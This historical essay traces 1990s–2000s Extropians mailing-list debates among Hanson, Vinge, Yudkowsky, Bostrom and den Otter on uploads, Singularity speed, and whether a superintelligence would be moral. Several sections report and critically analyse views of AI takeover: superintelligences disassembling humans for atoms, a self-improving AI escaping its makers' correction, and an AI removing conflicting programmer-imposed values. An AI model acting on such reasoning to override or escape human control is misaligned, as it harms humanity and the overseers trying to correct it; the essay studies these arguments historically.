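A second upload who is content with $4,500 can undercut the first, and her copies will take over the trade. Hanson expected this kind of selection to change what most minds wanted. Capable people who valued life even when it was hard would multiply fastest, and investors would lend to them, speeding this up. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whatever values brought a family of copies the best long-term return. Uploads who copied themselves just for company, or who spent money on "frills", would eventually lose out.

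A copy that ran out of money would face eviction from its brain. Hanson thought successful uploads would come to regard this kind of death as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because an earlier copy would carry on. Children would usually be a poor investment, since a trained adult could be copied at once, though he thought the desire for them might be the hardest to lose. The uploads would descend from humans and remember being human, but competition would remove some of what their originals lived for.

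In September 1996, a subscriber called Hara Ra objected that people in rich countries have fewer children, so prosperity might end population pressure. *Re: The Poor Masses* quotes Hanson as replying that some groups in rich countries still have large families and should dominate in the long run.

Hanson wanted uploading to come sooner. If politicians delayed it, computers would keep getting cheaper, and the first uploads could run fast and copy themselves widely from the start. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. He suspected that many of the first uploads would be cryonics patients, and in October 1999 he was still telling the list that their descendants might earn a large share of all future wealth. Extropians who had signed up to be frozen therefore had a personal stake in the forecast.

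He was fairly relaxed about an uprising. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next. Because groups that live apart fight more often, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people. He warned against treating them as property or banishing them to space, where Moravec had imagined putting unrestricted machines. The comparison works best while uploads and humans need each other, and it is weaker if uploads outnumber humans a hundred to one.

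Hanson's order of events now looks wrong, since AI has advanced much further than uploading. But the fall in wages he predicted requires only workers that are cheap to copy, and software designed from scratch would have the same effect as copied brains. He applied his warning about revolt to AIs too, and gave readers the same financial advice in case AI came first.

### September 1998: how strange and how fast

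Vinge's Singularity threatened this way of thinking, because nobody can work out wages in a world beyond human understanding. In 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the idea. He says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

Finney responded to the popular comparison that posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects by pointing out that insects cope with people quite well at their own level. A butterfly avoids humans as it avoids other large animals, which is often the right thing to do, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around people. Humans might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection could be an example. This is a fair answer to the claim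 that nothing can be known about posthumans. It isn't very reassuring, though, because a butterfly's instincts don't warn it about some human threats, such as plans to build on its meadow.

Vinge still leaned towards thinking superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

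Hanson was more concerned with speed. In *Singularity*, he accepted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually, but called it a radical claim that this would happen within a few decades and change everything a few years later. He doubted that faster processors make economies grow faster. He argued that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that the huge gains in computer speed over the past century had had little effect on growth. Finney answered that computers had so far done too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, an economy that kept pace with computing power might double every two years (a thirty-two-fold increase in a decade), and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

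He also attacked a calculation of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that computers as clever as people need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, which is now one year on the calendar, and the one after that takes six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's sum, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson saw no reason to trust the pattern, because he thought that doubling the number of computer researchers would not halve the time to the next doubling. Adding researchers isn't quite the same as speeding one up, though, since extra researchers get in one another's way. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sum as an illustration of feedback, and that his argument relied mainly on improvements in the quality of thought, which the sum left out.

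Hanson argued more broadly that people make the easiest improvements first. Better tools had made engineers far more capable without speeding up progress in computer chips, because chips had become harder to design. Max More also expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

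### Competition or conquest

If More was right about the pace, machines would gain wealth by selling things people wanted. Workers would notice the effect on their pay and have time to acquire shares or to upload. Vinge suggested that lasting technological unemployment would signal that the Singularity was coming, and that people should then ask "just who (or what) is getting the economic return". Biological people might end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth, but this would have happened through a long series of voluntary exchanges, and the Extropian Principles give no grounds for forbidding any of them.

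A sudden transition could produce the same distribution of wealth without the exchanges. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford thought those who went beyond humanity would still depend on ordinary people for physical necessities. Vinge disagreed, because he expected them to soon build their own infrastructure and have no special need of anyone left behind. Property would then be safe only as long as the stronger party chose to respect it, because nobody could prevent a seizure, even though the Principles would condemn it.

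Competition can also be deadly, as it would be for Hanson's evicted uploads, and the same change can seem slow to some and fast to others. Hanson calculated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as a person, so it would experience 1,300 years in five calendar years. It might remember a long and orderly history of trade and law, while its biological neighbours would remember losing their jobs within a few years.

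Some subscribers doubted that property would survive. In May 1999 Emlyn O'Regan argued that a Singularity must ruin the free market, along with most of Western culture. Another subscriber, Mark, answered that the free market had worked well for four and a half billion years. O'Regan replied that competition may have existed that long, but that didn't make it right.

Vinge hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be "ever so much safer". His worst case was a race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good, and each taking bigger risks as the end approached. He wrote that such a race might be a real extinction event. In mid-September 1998 he ranked the possibilities for the list and put a very sudden transition first, though he said it was foolish to bet.

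## The disputes of 1998 and 1999 over whether a superintelligence would be moral

If a superintelligence could manage without people, as Vinge expected, its treatment of them would depend on what it wanted. The list called superintelligent beings "Powers", a word taken from Vinge's fiction. On 7 September 1998, the second day of the list's open debate on Vinge's idea, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms".

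He defended this view in three long threads over the next seven months. His main opponents were den Otter, a subscriber who wanted to become a Power himself before anyone built one, and Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics. None of them wanted humanity to die, but they disagreed about how much to risk to prevent it.

### September 1998: whether to hurry

Yudkowsky described his change of view as losing an illusion. He had grown up wanting to be uploaded so that he could walk through the worlds of his favourite science fiction. When he read Vinge on the Singularity, he knew at once how he would spend his life, and a few months later he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). At that point he was sure that ethical Powers would keep him alive and make him one of them. By 1998 he thought that large parts of the essay were wrong and that his belief in ethical Powers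 had suited him too well. He now thought Powers might erase humanity simply because efficiency required it, even if nothing threatened them.

Yudkowsky tried to make the prospect of humanity's death bearable. He wrote that every other generation has died and that humanity will certainly be dead in a billion years, and he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". But earlier generations left other people to carry on, and a billion years is a lot to give up. He added that his commitment would hardly change if the probability of survival, or of life having any meaning, were anywhere between 0% and 90%.

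He had ended by suggesting that people might not die at all. Den Otter (1998) replied the same day that nobody could rely on that. He thought only a handful of people understood what was coming, most of them transhumanists with unusual technical talent. He argued that they should watch the relevant technologies, get rich by any effective means and set up a laboratory to turn humans into superintelligences through gradual enhancement and uploading, rather than start from AI.

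Yudkowsky answered the next day that enhancing people was "too damn slow". He said it would take at least a decade and would work properly only if it began in infancy. The first enhanced people would build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind was easier than untangling one that had evolved, and he trusted humans even less than AIs. He didn't think the world had a decade before it ended in a Singularity, a nuclear war or a "nanowar", fought with molecular machines. He also saw no advantage for the transhumanists, who had no money and no power. When another subscriber asked about uploading, Yudkowsky said that by the time nanotechnology was advanced enough for it, somebody would already have reduced the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo".

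On 9 September den Otter compared the risk of a worldwide disaster during the extra time needed to make a superintelligence out of humans with the risk that an AI built sooner would kill everyone. He favoured waiting because he thought a refuge in space was feasible within a decade or two. But he described the delay as a "few extra years/months", whereas Yudkowsky was thinking of ten years or more.

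He also thought "what's safer" was a better question than "what's easier". People who enhance themselves keep at least some of the control they would hand over by building an AI. He asked whether Yudkowsky, who might trust AIs more than humans, also trusted them more than himself. In den Otter's plan, the participants would watch one another closely and all upload at the same moment, so that none of them would be second. After that, "all bets are off", and the plan does not protect them from what the others may do.

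Two new mailing lists came up in the exchange. Mitchell Porter, whom Hanson had invited to comment on Vinge, set up one on how to achieve superintelligence. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) recommended the other, on how to survive superintelligence, which was named Transtopia.

### The essays behind Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky had already tried to work out how a machine might become superintelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) responded to More's doubt that an AI as clever as a person would quickly become far cleverer. His answer relied on *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his long design for a "seed AI", a program that improves its own code. He had started the design as part of that answer, until he realised it needed its own page.

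The argument is that greater intelligence lets the program write more efficient code, which gives it greater intelligence on the same hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain of 10 points makes possible a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The program stalls after gaining about 20 points. If every gain of 10 makes possible another 10 or more, it keeps improving. Yudkowsky called the level where this begins the Transcend Point. He guessed that a program would reach it when it came to understand its own architecture, while still less able than a human, and would then quickly pass the human level. If it got stuck at the human level, he thought it would stay there for ten years at most.

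One objection he took seriously was that nearly all humans think at roughly the same level, so that level might be a barrier for every kind of mind. He replied that people can't rewire their own brains, so we can learn little from human experience about a mind that can. He still said several times that More could be right.

If Yudkowsky was right about the feedback, an AI would outgrow its makers before they could correct it, and any rule they had imposed would have to survive repeated rewriting by a mind smarter than theirs. He had told den Otter in September that the outcome would depend much less on a Singularity's starting conditions than on external factors. He thought the starting conditions would matter only if the makers shielded the AI from the truth with "unstable forms of insanity".

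*Singularity Analysis* also lists reasons why superintelligences might leave people alone. Yudkowsky rated it moderately probable that they would escape to a more hospitable universe, and gave the same rating to the possibility that they would become certain no goal has any value and stop acting. He gave a low probability to a "compact" under which each superintelligence reserves a quintillionth of its capacity for the species that made it. The idea was that one species in a quintillion might be able to check how earlier superintelligences had behaved before building its own, and would refuse to build one if they had killed their makers. Such a bargain would preserve humanity even if humanity had no value in itself. In March 1999 Yudkowsky returned to this idea with still smaller fractions, and said he would give up his own life to free his share of the resources.

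He did not worry about the possibility that nothing has value, because it "cancels out" of any decision about where to put one's effort. He based his December argument on that remark.

### December 1998: a chain of logic and its missing link

The December thread began to turn on morality when Paul Hughes (no relation of the argument's other Hughes, as far as anyone has shown) said that he would choose survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 2 December that Hughes was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". Natural selection shaped human desires because they helped genes to spread, so he saw no reason to think that they were correct. He wanted goals that were correct in the way that a belief about the size of the moon can be correct. Another subscriber asked how he got from there to wanting a Singularity, and the next day he set out his reasoning, which comes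 to this:

1. Either nothing has any value, or at least one thing does.
2. If nothing does, no choice matters, so people can act as if something does.
3. Nobody yet knows what it is.
4. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out.
5. A superintelligence will act on what it finds.
6. So people should create one.

The second step is sound as far as it goes. Let p be the probability that something has value. If nothing does, every action is worth zero, so when someone compares actions A and B,

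value of A − value of B = p × (value of A if something matters − value of B if something matters)

A small p shrinks the difference but never reverses it, so whichever action is better at 99% is also better at 1%. The formula doesn't determine which action that is, so Yudkowsky needed the remaining steps. He also assumed that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's opinion. He reasoned that if this was false, nobody could fault him for acting as if it were true. His questioner objected that the answers might vary from person to person and still bind each of them. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible, but thought it no more plausible than his own version.

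On 4 December Yudkowsky told Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself, but was willing to accept that it "may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would leave the decision to superintelligence even if he knew that everyone would die as a result. Assuming that anything has value, he gave a 98% probability to the Singularity being good and only 40% to human awareness being good. He said he could not decide whether a time traveller should cause or prevent the supposed extermination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons.

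Hughes answered with a comparison from *Star Trek*. He would rather resist the Borg, who absorb other species into a collective mind, and hope to become something like an Organian, a being of great intelligence that remains itself. He thought both paths might lead to unlimited rewards, but only the second would preserve his awareness, the thing he was surest he had. Yudkowsky had already replied that being sure of something doesn't make it valuable. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he thought superintelligence was obviously preferable.

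### Bostrom's first objection: people already know something

On 4 December, in *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Bostrom (1998) challenged the third step. He pointed out that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could write down many such truths without a complete moral theory. One of them might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity and become posthuman. Bostrom was fairly sure that they should postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would greatly improve that chance.

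Three hours later Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know torture was wrong. He thought there was at least a 90% chance that it was not right, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He said the ends could not justify the means for him or any other being short of superintelligence. But if keeping people alive was "really and truly and objectively the moral thing to do", superintelligences would see that and act on it, and if it wasn't, they would not be bound to. He applied the same rule to killing people. He asked why anyone should try to impose moral guesses on beings who could find the answer.

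He didn't mind in principle if the Singularity came later, as long as it came in the next thousand years or so. The universe was already fifteen billion years old, and he was willing to wait for a better chance of success. But he thought delay made success less likely, because it gave humanity longer to wipe itself out. Bostrom's one-year example assumes the opposite, so they disagreed about the facts as well as morality.

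Bostrom had added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it's unsurprising if their meaning has something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky parodied this by replacing "morality" with "reality" and moving the argument back five hundred years, when it would have supported a flat Earth. It's fair to say that a belief isn't true just because it has a human origin. But people learned that the Earth is round from observations that flat-earthers could check, and Yudkowsky's only comparable test for morality was to build a superintelligence and see what it did.

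On 6 December Yudkowsky wrote that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement" about the third step, since Bostrom didn't claim absolute certainty either. This conclusion was hasty, because Bostrom had said that nothing in his argument changed if one spoke of probabilities. Someone who is 90% confident that human lives matter has a strong reason to protect them, even without being certain.

### Bostrom's second objection: knowing and wanting

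Bostrom's more lasting objection was to the fifth step, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and act on it, now called moral convergence. In a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's reply of 6 December, Bostrom agreed that such a mind should be able to tell good from bad. But he noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. He argued that what a mind does with its moral knowledge depends on how much it cares, so he wanted to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, along with a high value on human survival.

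Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", and referred Bostrom to a "Prime Directive of AI" in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. If programmers gave an AI the wrong values, he argued, it might find that those values conflicted with what it had worked out to be right, and might "try to remove the source of the conflict". He also asked how Bostrom would define "human". If the definition was too rigid, an AI devoted to human survival might forbid people to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and keep them alive and screaming for an unimaginably long time. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI searching for correct answers would cancel out its makers' mistakes, and feared that one with fixed values would magnify them.

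Yudkowsky gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of leading to a paradise in cases where humanity would otherwise be exterminated. He thought humans would also have to give up enhancing their intelligence or accept the same constraints on their own minds. Lasting constraints on human minds, he thought, would reduce the odds to one in ten thousand. When Bostrom said that we would want superintelligences to be kind to us whether or not kindness was moral, Yudkowsky said that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

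Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. In his last reply, on 7 December, Bostrom (1998) proposed climbing into the driver's seat before it picked up speed. His plan was for people to define a moral system that placed great value on their survival and gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. They wouldn't have to spell out every case, because a superintelligence could work out what they had meant. To guard against something like the screaming immortals, he suggested a clause allowing humans or their descendants to overrule other laws by democratic decision. He admitted that if people still got the values wrong, they might be finished.

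Bostrom also offered an argument that Yudkowsky could accept without giving up his own premises. The universe has room for a few inefficient humans, Bostrom argued, so sparing them would sacrifice little, whereas destroying them would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did if human life turned out to have great moral value. Yudkowsky himself gave a 40% chance that human awareness has value, which makes this a strong argument for sparing humans as a precaution. Bostrom would have spared them even if doing so was slightly immoral, because people want to live, and he would not vote to "engineer our own martyrdom".

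He did not explain how to give a machine a strong desire for anything, though he hoped to write a paper on controlling superintelligences over the Christmas holiday. Yudkowsky's plan had the same gap. An AI that looks for correct moral answers and acts on them must already want to do what is correct, and somebody has to give it that motive. Even if intelligence were enough to find the answers, it might not supply the motive.

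Yudkowsky came close to making superintelligences moral by definition. On 11 January 1999 he described objective morality as an unknown physical object that corresponds roughly to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". The next day he suggested defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI". Under that definition superintelligences would be moral whatever they did, so calling them moral would reassure no one. He said in the same post that he didn't necessarily believe in objective morality and only thought it best to act as if it existed. He was clearer about his loyalties, writing, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He expected no special treatment in return. In a post of December 2004 he said he had been mistaken to believe that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent, and thought he would have made the mistake even if the Extropians had never pressed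 him on the subject.

Billy Brown, another subscriber, agreed with Yudkowsky that humans couldn't impose lasting constraints on a mind that rewrites itself, but asked why anyone should build one (Brown, 1998). He proposed a program that has a single goal, stops running once it reaches that goal, has no awareness of its own thinking and cannot recode itself while running. People could use it to write better software, including better AIs, and perhaps to enhance human minds before an AI took over. Brown thought this program would be easier to build than a seed AI. But if people used it to write better AIs, one of those might be the kind of mind he wanted to avoid.

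### March 1999: the argument as a bet

By the spring Yudkowsky had given odds and dates to explain his urgency. *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quotes them from the post it answers. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it". He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but that nanowar would probably come before 2015. His earliest dates were 2003 for nanowar and 2006 for the success of his own AI project. He thought a human could become the first Power in 2025 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2040. Given these odds, Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could be choosy about the kind of Singularity they got.

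Den Otter replied that "we _must_ be choosy." He would accept a Singularity only if he became a Power himself, and he preferred no Singularity to living at the mercy of "posthuman Gods". To him, a human Power was no better than an AI one unless he was that Power. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until they could transcend, and should move to Mars in the meantime to avoid the war. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the war and underestimated the Powers. He had no interest in what objective morality might require, and said that if it told him to die, it could "go and kiss my ass".

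Yudkowsky answered within hours. He argued that if AI Powers were hostile, human Powers almost certainly would be too, so only the first human to become a Power would gain anything. With six billion people alive, den Otter's chance of being first was nominally one in six billion, and could not possibly exceed one in a hundred. Everyone who reasoned like him would also try to sabotage everyone else. A quickly built AI, however, might turn out to be a good friend and upgrade people gently. Yudkowsky concluded that building one gave den Otter better odds of getting whatever he wanted, "almost regardless" of how likely AIs were to be hostile.

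The following table reconstructs this as a decision problem, though neither man drew it up that way. It includes another of Yudkowsky's estimates, which Brown quotes in the same thread, that the Powers' treatment of humans was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". It treats the 30% as the chance of lasting until an AI arrives in 2020. Adding the assumption that the risk is the same every year gives a yearly risk of about 5.6% and a 9.5% chance of lasting until 2040.

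| | Build an AI quickly (2020) | Hold AI back until a human can become a Power (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts that long | 30% | 9.5% |
| Powers turn out to be kind | 50% | 50% |
| You do well because the first Power is kind | 15% | 4.8% |
| Powers are hostile, but you are the first one | 0% | 0.05% |
| You do well, in total | 15% | 4.8% |

For anyone who would accept a kind Power, hurrying is about three times as good as waiting. Nearly all of the difference comes from the dates. If people could wait until 2040 without adding to the danger, both routes would be at about 15%, with waiting very slightly ahead. Den Otter's refuge on Mars is relevant here because it was meant to make waiting safe. Yudkowsky put its chances at effectively zero, and asked why he should help build a colony if only den Otter was going to transcend.

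The coin toss matters much less as long as AI and human Powers are equally likely to be kind. Waiting would then be the better choice only if the chance of kindness were below about half of one per cent, so Yudkowsky's "almost regardless" is justified. That conclusion depends on his claim that human Powers would be no kinder than AIs. If human Powers were certain to be kind, waiting would give 9.5%, and it would be the better choice if the chance of a kind AI were below about 32%.

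Yudkowsky's "making it" could also mean surviving both the war and the Powers. The chance of lasting until 2020 is then 60%, and haste gives a 30% chance of a happy outcome, against about 19% for waiting. On this reading, if human Powers were reliably kind, the chance from waiting would rise to 37%, higher than from haste. Yudkowsky thought the gap was much wider than in these figures, with the coin toss worth ten times as much as all other happy outcomes combined. For the table to produce that ratio, humanity's chance of lasting until 2040 would have to be about 3%.

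Yudkowsky used the figure of one in a hundred to make waiting look hopeless, but it barely affects the result. Even if den Otter were certain to be the first Power, waiting would give him only 9.5%. If he counts life under someone else's Power as worthless, the quick route gives him nothing and waiting gives him about a tenth of one per cent. He should then wait as long as his chance is above zero.

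Den Otter refused to live at a Power's mercy, so he didn't count survival under a kind Power as winning. That led him to a different answer, and no estimate of Yudkowsky's could have changed it. His refusal is harder to reconcile with his claim in the same post that seeking to live and prosper is always a good decision because it buys time to think. Someone who believed that would surely prefer a 15% chance of a long life under a kind Power to a far smaller chance of becoming a Power. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the war, arguing that a Power might decide to be benevolent but self-copying nanomachines would never decide not to eat people.

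The dates turned out to be the weakest figures. There was no nanowar before 2015 and no seed AI by 2020, and the case for haste had relied most on the danger of those years.

### Others who took sides

Brown also wanted to go fast, but he was far more optimistic. He thought humanity had a very good chance even without an early AI. If self-improvement was easy, he argued, an AI would move on to technologies so exotic that it would hardly care about its supply of atoms. If it was hard, there would be a society of improving minds and no single Power. He opposed delay because more people would die before practical immortality arrived.

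Michael Lorrey accepted that humans might upload first but thought that under den Otter's rule nobody ever would, because each person would block everyone else until he could upload himself. He suggested screening the first candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. den Otter replied that the worst candidates would cheat the machines or bribe the investigators, and that the rich and powerful would never agree to a test. He added that even the kindest person might turn into a "genocydal Power". He preferred a small group who pooled their money and transcended together. But his objection to Lorrey's candidates also applies to his own group, since each member would face several other Powers.

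In a message to Crocker, Yudkowsky said he thought this dispute depended on his belief that, with enough superintelligence, either of them would arrive at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". If so, it makes little difference whose mind becomes the first Power, and the main danger is that a half-enhanced mind runs amok before becoming one. Bostrom's plan for built-in values and den Otter's wish to go first both assume instead that a mature Power still reflects its starting point, which would make the choice of the first mind extremely important.

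On 29 March, Lyle Burkhead told the others that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists, and that nobody would need to sabotage den Otter because he was incapable of having any effect on the physical world. He quoted a milder complaint from Sandberg, who doubted that technology advances in sudden jumps and thought that when one group has an invention, others usually have it too or are close. Yudkowsky agreed that Mars was a fantasy, but wrote that no "mysterious protective field" guards humanity from its own mistakes, so a large chance of destruction is not absurd merely because it sounds strange. His argument answers the charge of strangeness well, but it doesn't support an estimate of 70% over one of 7%.

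A few days later Burkhead said that he preferred amplifying human intelligence, starting with his own, and saw no need for a runaway process. Yudkowsky repeated that this would take too long. In January, Chris Wolcomb had sorted people by whether they thought the Singularity was inevitable and whether they wanted it soon. Sandberg declined to join any camp and asked about people who didn't think it was inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it.

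The two main opponents, den Otter and Yudkowsky, were still arguing in July. den Otter described building an AI and hoping for kindness as "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity down. den Otter agreed that both were extremely risky but thought the Singularity had far more destructive potential. On 28 July Yudkowsky argued that if the first uploads were charitable, it would be much safer to go second, because the pioneers would be more like suicide volunteers. den Otter planned to test the procedure on animals and then on people who didn't grasp what uploading could do for them. Yudkowsky asked whether he planned to grab derelicts off the street. den Otter replied in August that he wouldn't need to, because eager and "relatively 'clueless'" volunteers, perhaps serious gamers, would be easy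 to find.

By November Yudkowsky was crediting den Otter as the only person consistent enough to admit that anyone who doesn't want AIs to transcend shouldn't want other humans to do so either. Den Otter corrected him, saying that he objected to anyone or anything getting a head start. In March 2000 Yudkowsky asked to resume the argument, which had stopped for no particular reason after months of very long posts. He wrote in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that humans and AIs lie on a continuum of possible minds, and that if a group of people could safely be the first to upload, somebody could also build an AI to do the same job.

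## From waiting for superintelligence to designing its goals, 2000–2006

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and trusted it to find out what was right. By May 2004, he thought most people trying to build one would accidentally kill everyone if they succeeded. He changed his mind in several steps and has dated the decisive one to late 2002.

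### The Singularitarian Principles

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works towards it. He dated the text 1 January 2000 but revised it on 19 April 2001, and it seems to mix passages from both periods. He anticipates the creation of the Singularity Institute in one passage, but in another he treats Friendly AI, which he only began to write up in September 2000, as already invented.

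He required Singularitarians to share whatever fate they expected for everyone else. They could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as they expected to die too. He called anyone who hoped to be the first upload and leave other people "out in the cold" a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian. He named nobody, but den Otter had spent months defending a similar ambition in arguments with him.

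Yudkowsky hoped that every human being would grow endlessly, an outcome he called Apotheosis. But he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that "contravenes the ultimate good". In his view, superintelligences might break people up for their atoms and be right to do it, in which case anyone who fully understood the issues "would agree and commit suicide". He recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. In the revised text he still called this "probably true", but added that nobody knows whether such ethics would look like kindness.

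He also described a "Shiva-Singularity", in which the new minds certainly kill everybody, including Singularitarians. He thought all of humanity might still be able to share this goal, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He gave no evidence that anyone outside his own circle would want it.

The Principles calls for an AI that aims at whatever is objectively right. Human wishes decide its goal only if nothing is objectively right, and in that case Yudkowsky would choose Apotheosis. Whether humanity survives therefore depends on what the AI, rather than humans, discovers about morality.

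He was still in a hurry, because about 150,000 people died every day and he wanted all four of his grandparents to live to see the Singularity. He still expected a nanowar, yet he opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one such technology would make laws against AI easier to pass. He also feared that transhumanists would start sabotaging one another, since the technology one of them dreaded was often another's best hope.

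### The institute and Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in July 2000 with start-up money from Brian Atkins. It planned to write the AI itself once it could afford to, and Yudkowsky used SL4 to argue about how to do it.

That September he told the Extropians that he would take time off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a small paper on making an AI friendly. It took him eight months. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 18 April that the small paper was more than twice as long as the rest of the design. He kept the words "probably true" when he revised the Principles the next day.

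He launched the full version in June. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make plans about the real world. He wanted this to hold for AIs far beyond the human level, so he ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false. He also assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

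In December 1998 he had told Bostrom that building values into a superintelligence was exactly the wrong answer. Now he was designing its goals himself, though he still worried that the programmers would get them wrong. To show how an AI might share people's aims without sharing their mistakes, he imagined a planet where politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. He admitted that he couldn't think of an interesting real moral dispute that people had argued entirely as a disagreement about how to reach a shared goal.

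Yudkowsky described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If a later researcher found a better philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. It would also keep to the "intuitive aspects of friendliness, such as not killing off humans". These demands could conflict because, as he had often pointed out, a better philosophy might conceivably recommend killing off humans. He said he was describing perfection and would consider trade-offs later. In this design, human judgement supplies the goals, beginning with what the programmers intended, and human survival is close to a fixed requirement.

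His opinion of governments had not changed. He marked regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up the technology) with minus signs in the table of contents.

### Which belief gave way, and when

In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his mistake. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), returned to the argument he had given the Extropians in December 1998, that a superintelligence would discover what has value, if anything does, and act on it. He now thought he had gone wrong by assuming, without noticing, that "right" means whatever would compel any mind that understood it. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that nothing would compel every mind, because a mind is a physical system, and for any system that reacts to an argument in one way, somebody could in principle build another that reacts differently.

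In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that his first doubt came in 2000, when he wondered whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them. Such people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. So he set out to give the AI a fallback morality, in case it found no true one. He thought of this as a small repair, but it forced him to ask how to write a morality into a program, which he had never worked on in detail.

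The repair hardly changed his plans at first. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, recalls that he dropped a 1999 scheme for an open-source crash programme but still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. Treating Friendly AI as insurance let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without having to stop.

A science-fiction story he was trying to write put an end to this. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the plot involved a physical effect that forces a particular outcome with no mind behind it. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect was a third thing that also produced particular outcomes. He called all three *optimization processes*, meaning processes that squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An AI of this kind has a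 model that predicts what each action would lead to, and a function that scores the results. If somebody replaces the function, the same machinery steers just as competently towards a different outcome, whether that outcome is good or worthless.

He then saw that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. It would presumably have done this because an AI still looking for its goal has a reason to gather whatever would help with any goal. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the realisation to late 2002. He decided he had to say he wasn't ready to write code, though he knew this would lower his standing among AI researchers. He also saw that being more careful than every rival would not make his own project safe. That undermines the bet he had offered den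 Otter in 1999, because hurrying gains very little if an AI without designed goals has almost no chance of being kind.

Yudkowsky warned his readers that he was unsure of the order of these events, and even of the year. The dated posts show that some of his recollections were wrong. He writes in the memoir that until 2001 he had assumed AI couldn't be dangerous, but in 1998 he told the Extropians that Powers might take people apart for spare atoms. He had believed for years that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he didn't realize until 2002 that it could destroy everything people valued in pursuit of a worthless goal.

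In the post, Yudkowsky also presents his doubt of 2000 as a stray thought of his own and doesn't mention Bostrom. But Bostrom had made much the same point to him in December 1998, saying that people would want superintelligences to be kind whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky may have appreciated the point only later, or reached it another way.

In an earlier account, from 2004, he wrote that he made his blunder at sixteen and didn't acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He turned twenty in September 1999, so the dates roughly agree. But in that version he immediately asked what would happen if the programmers made a mistake, and he doesn't mention Atkins or a fallback for a meaningless universe.

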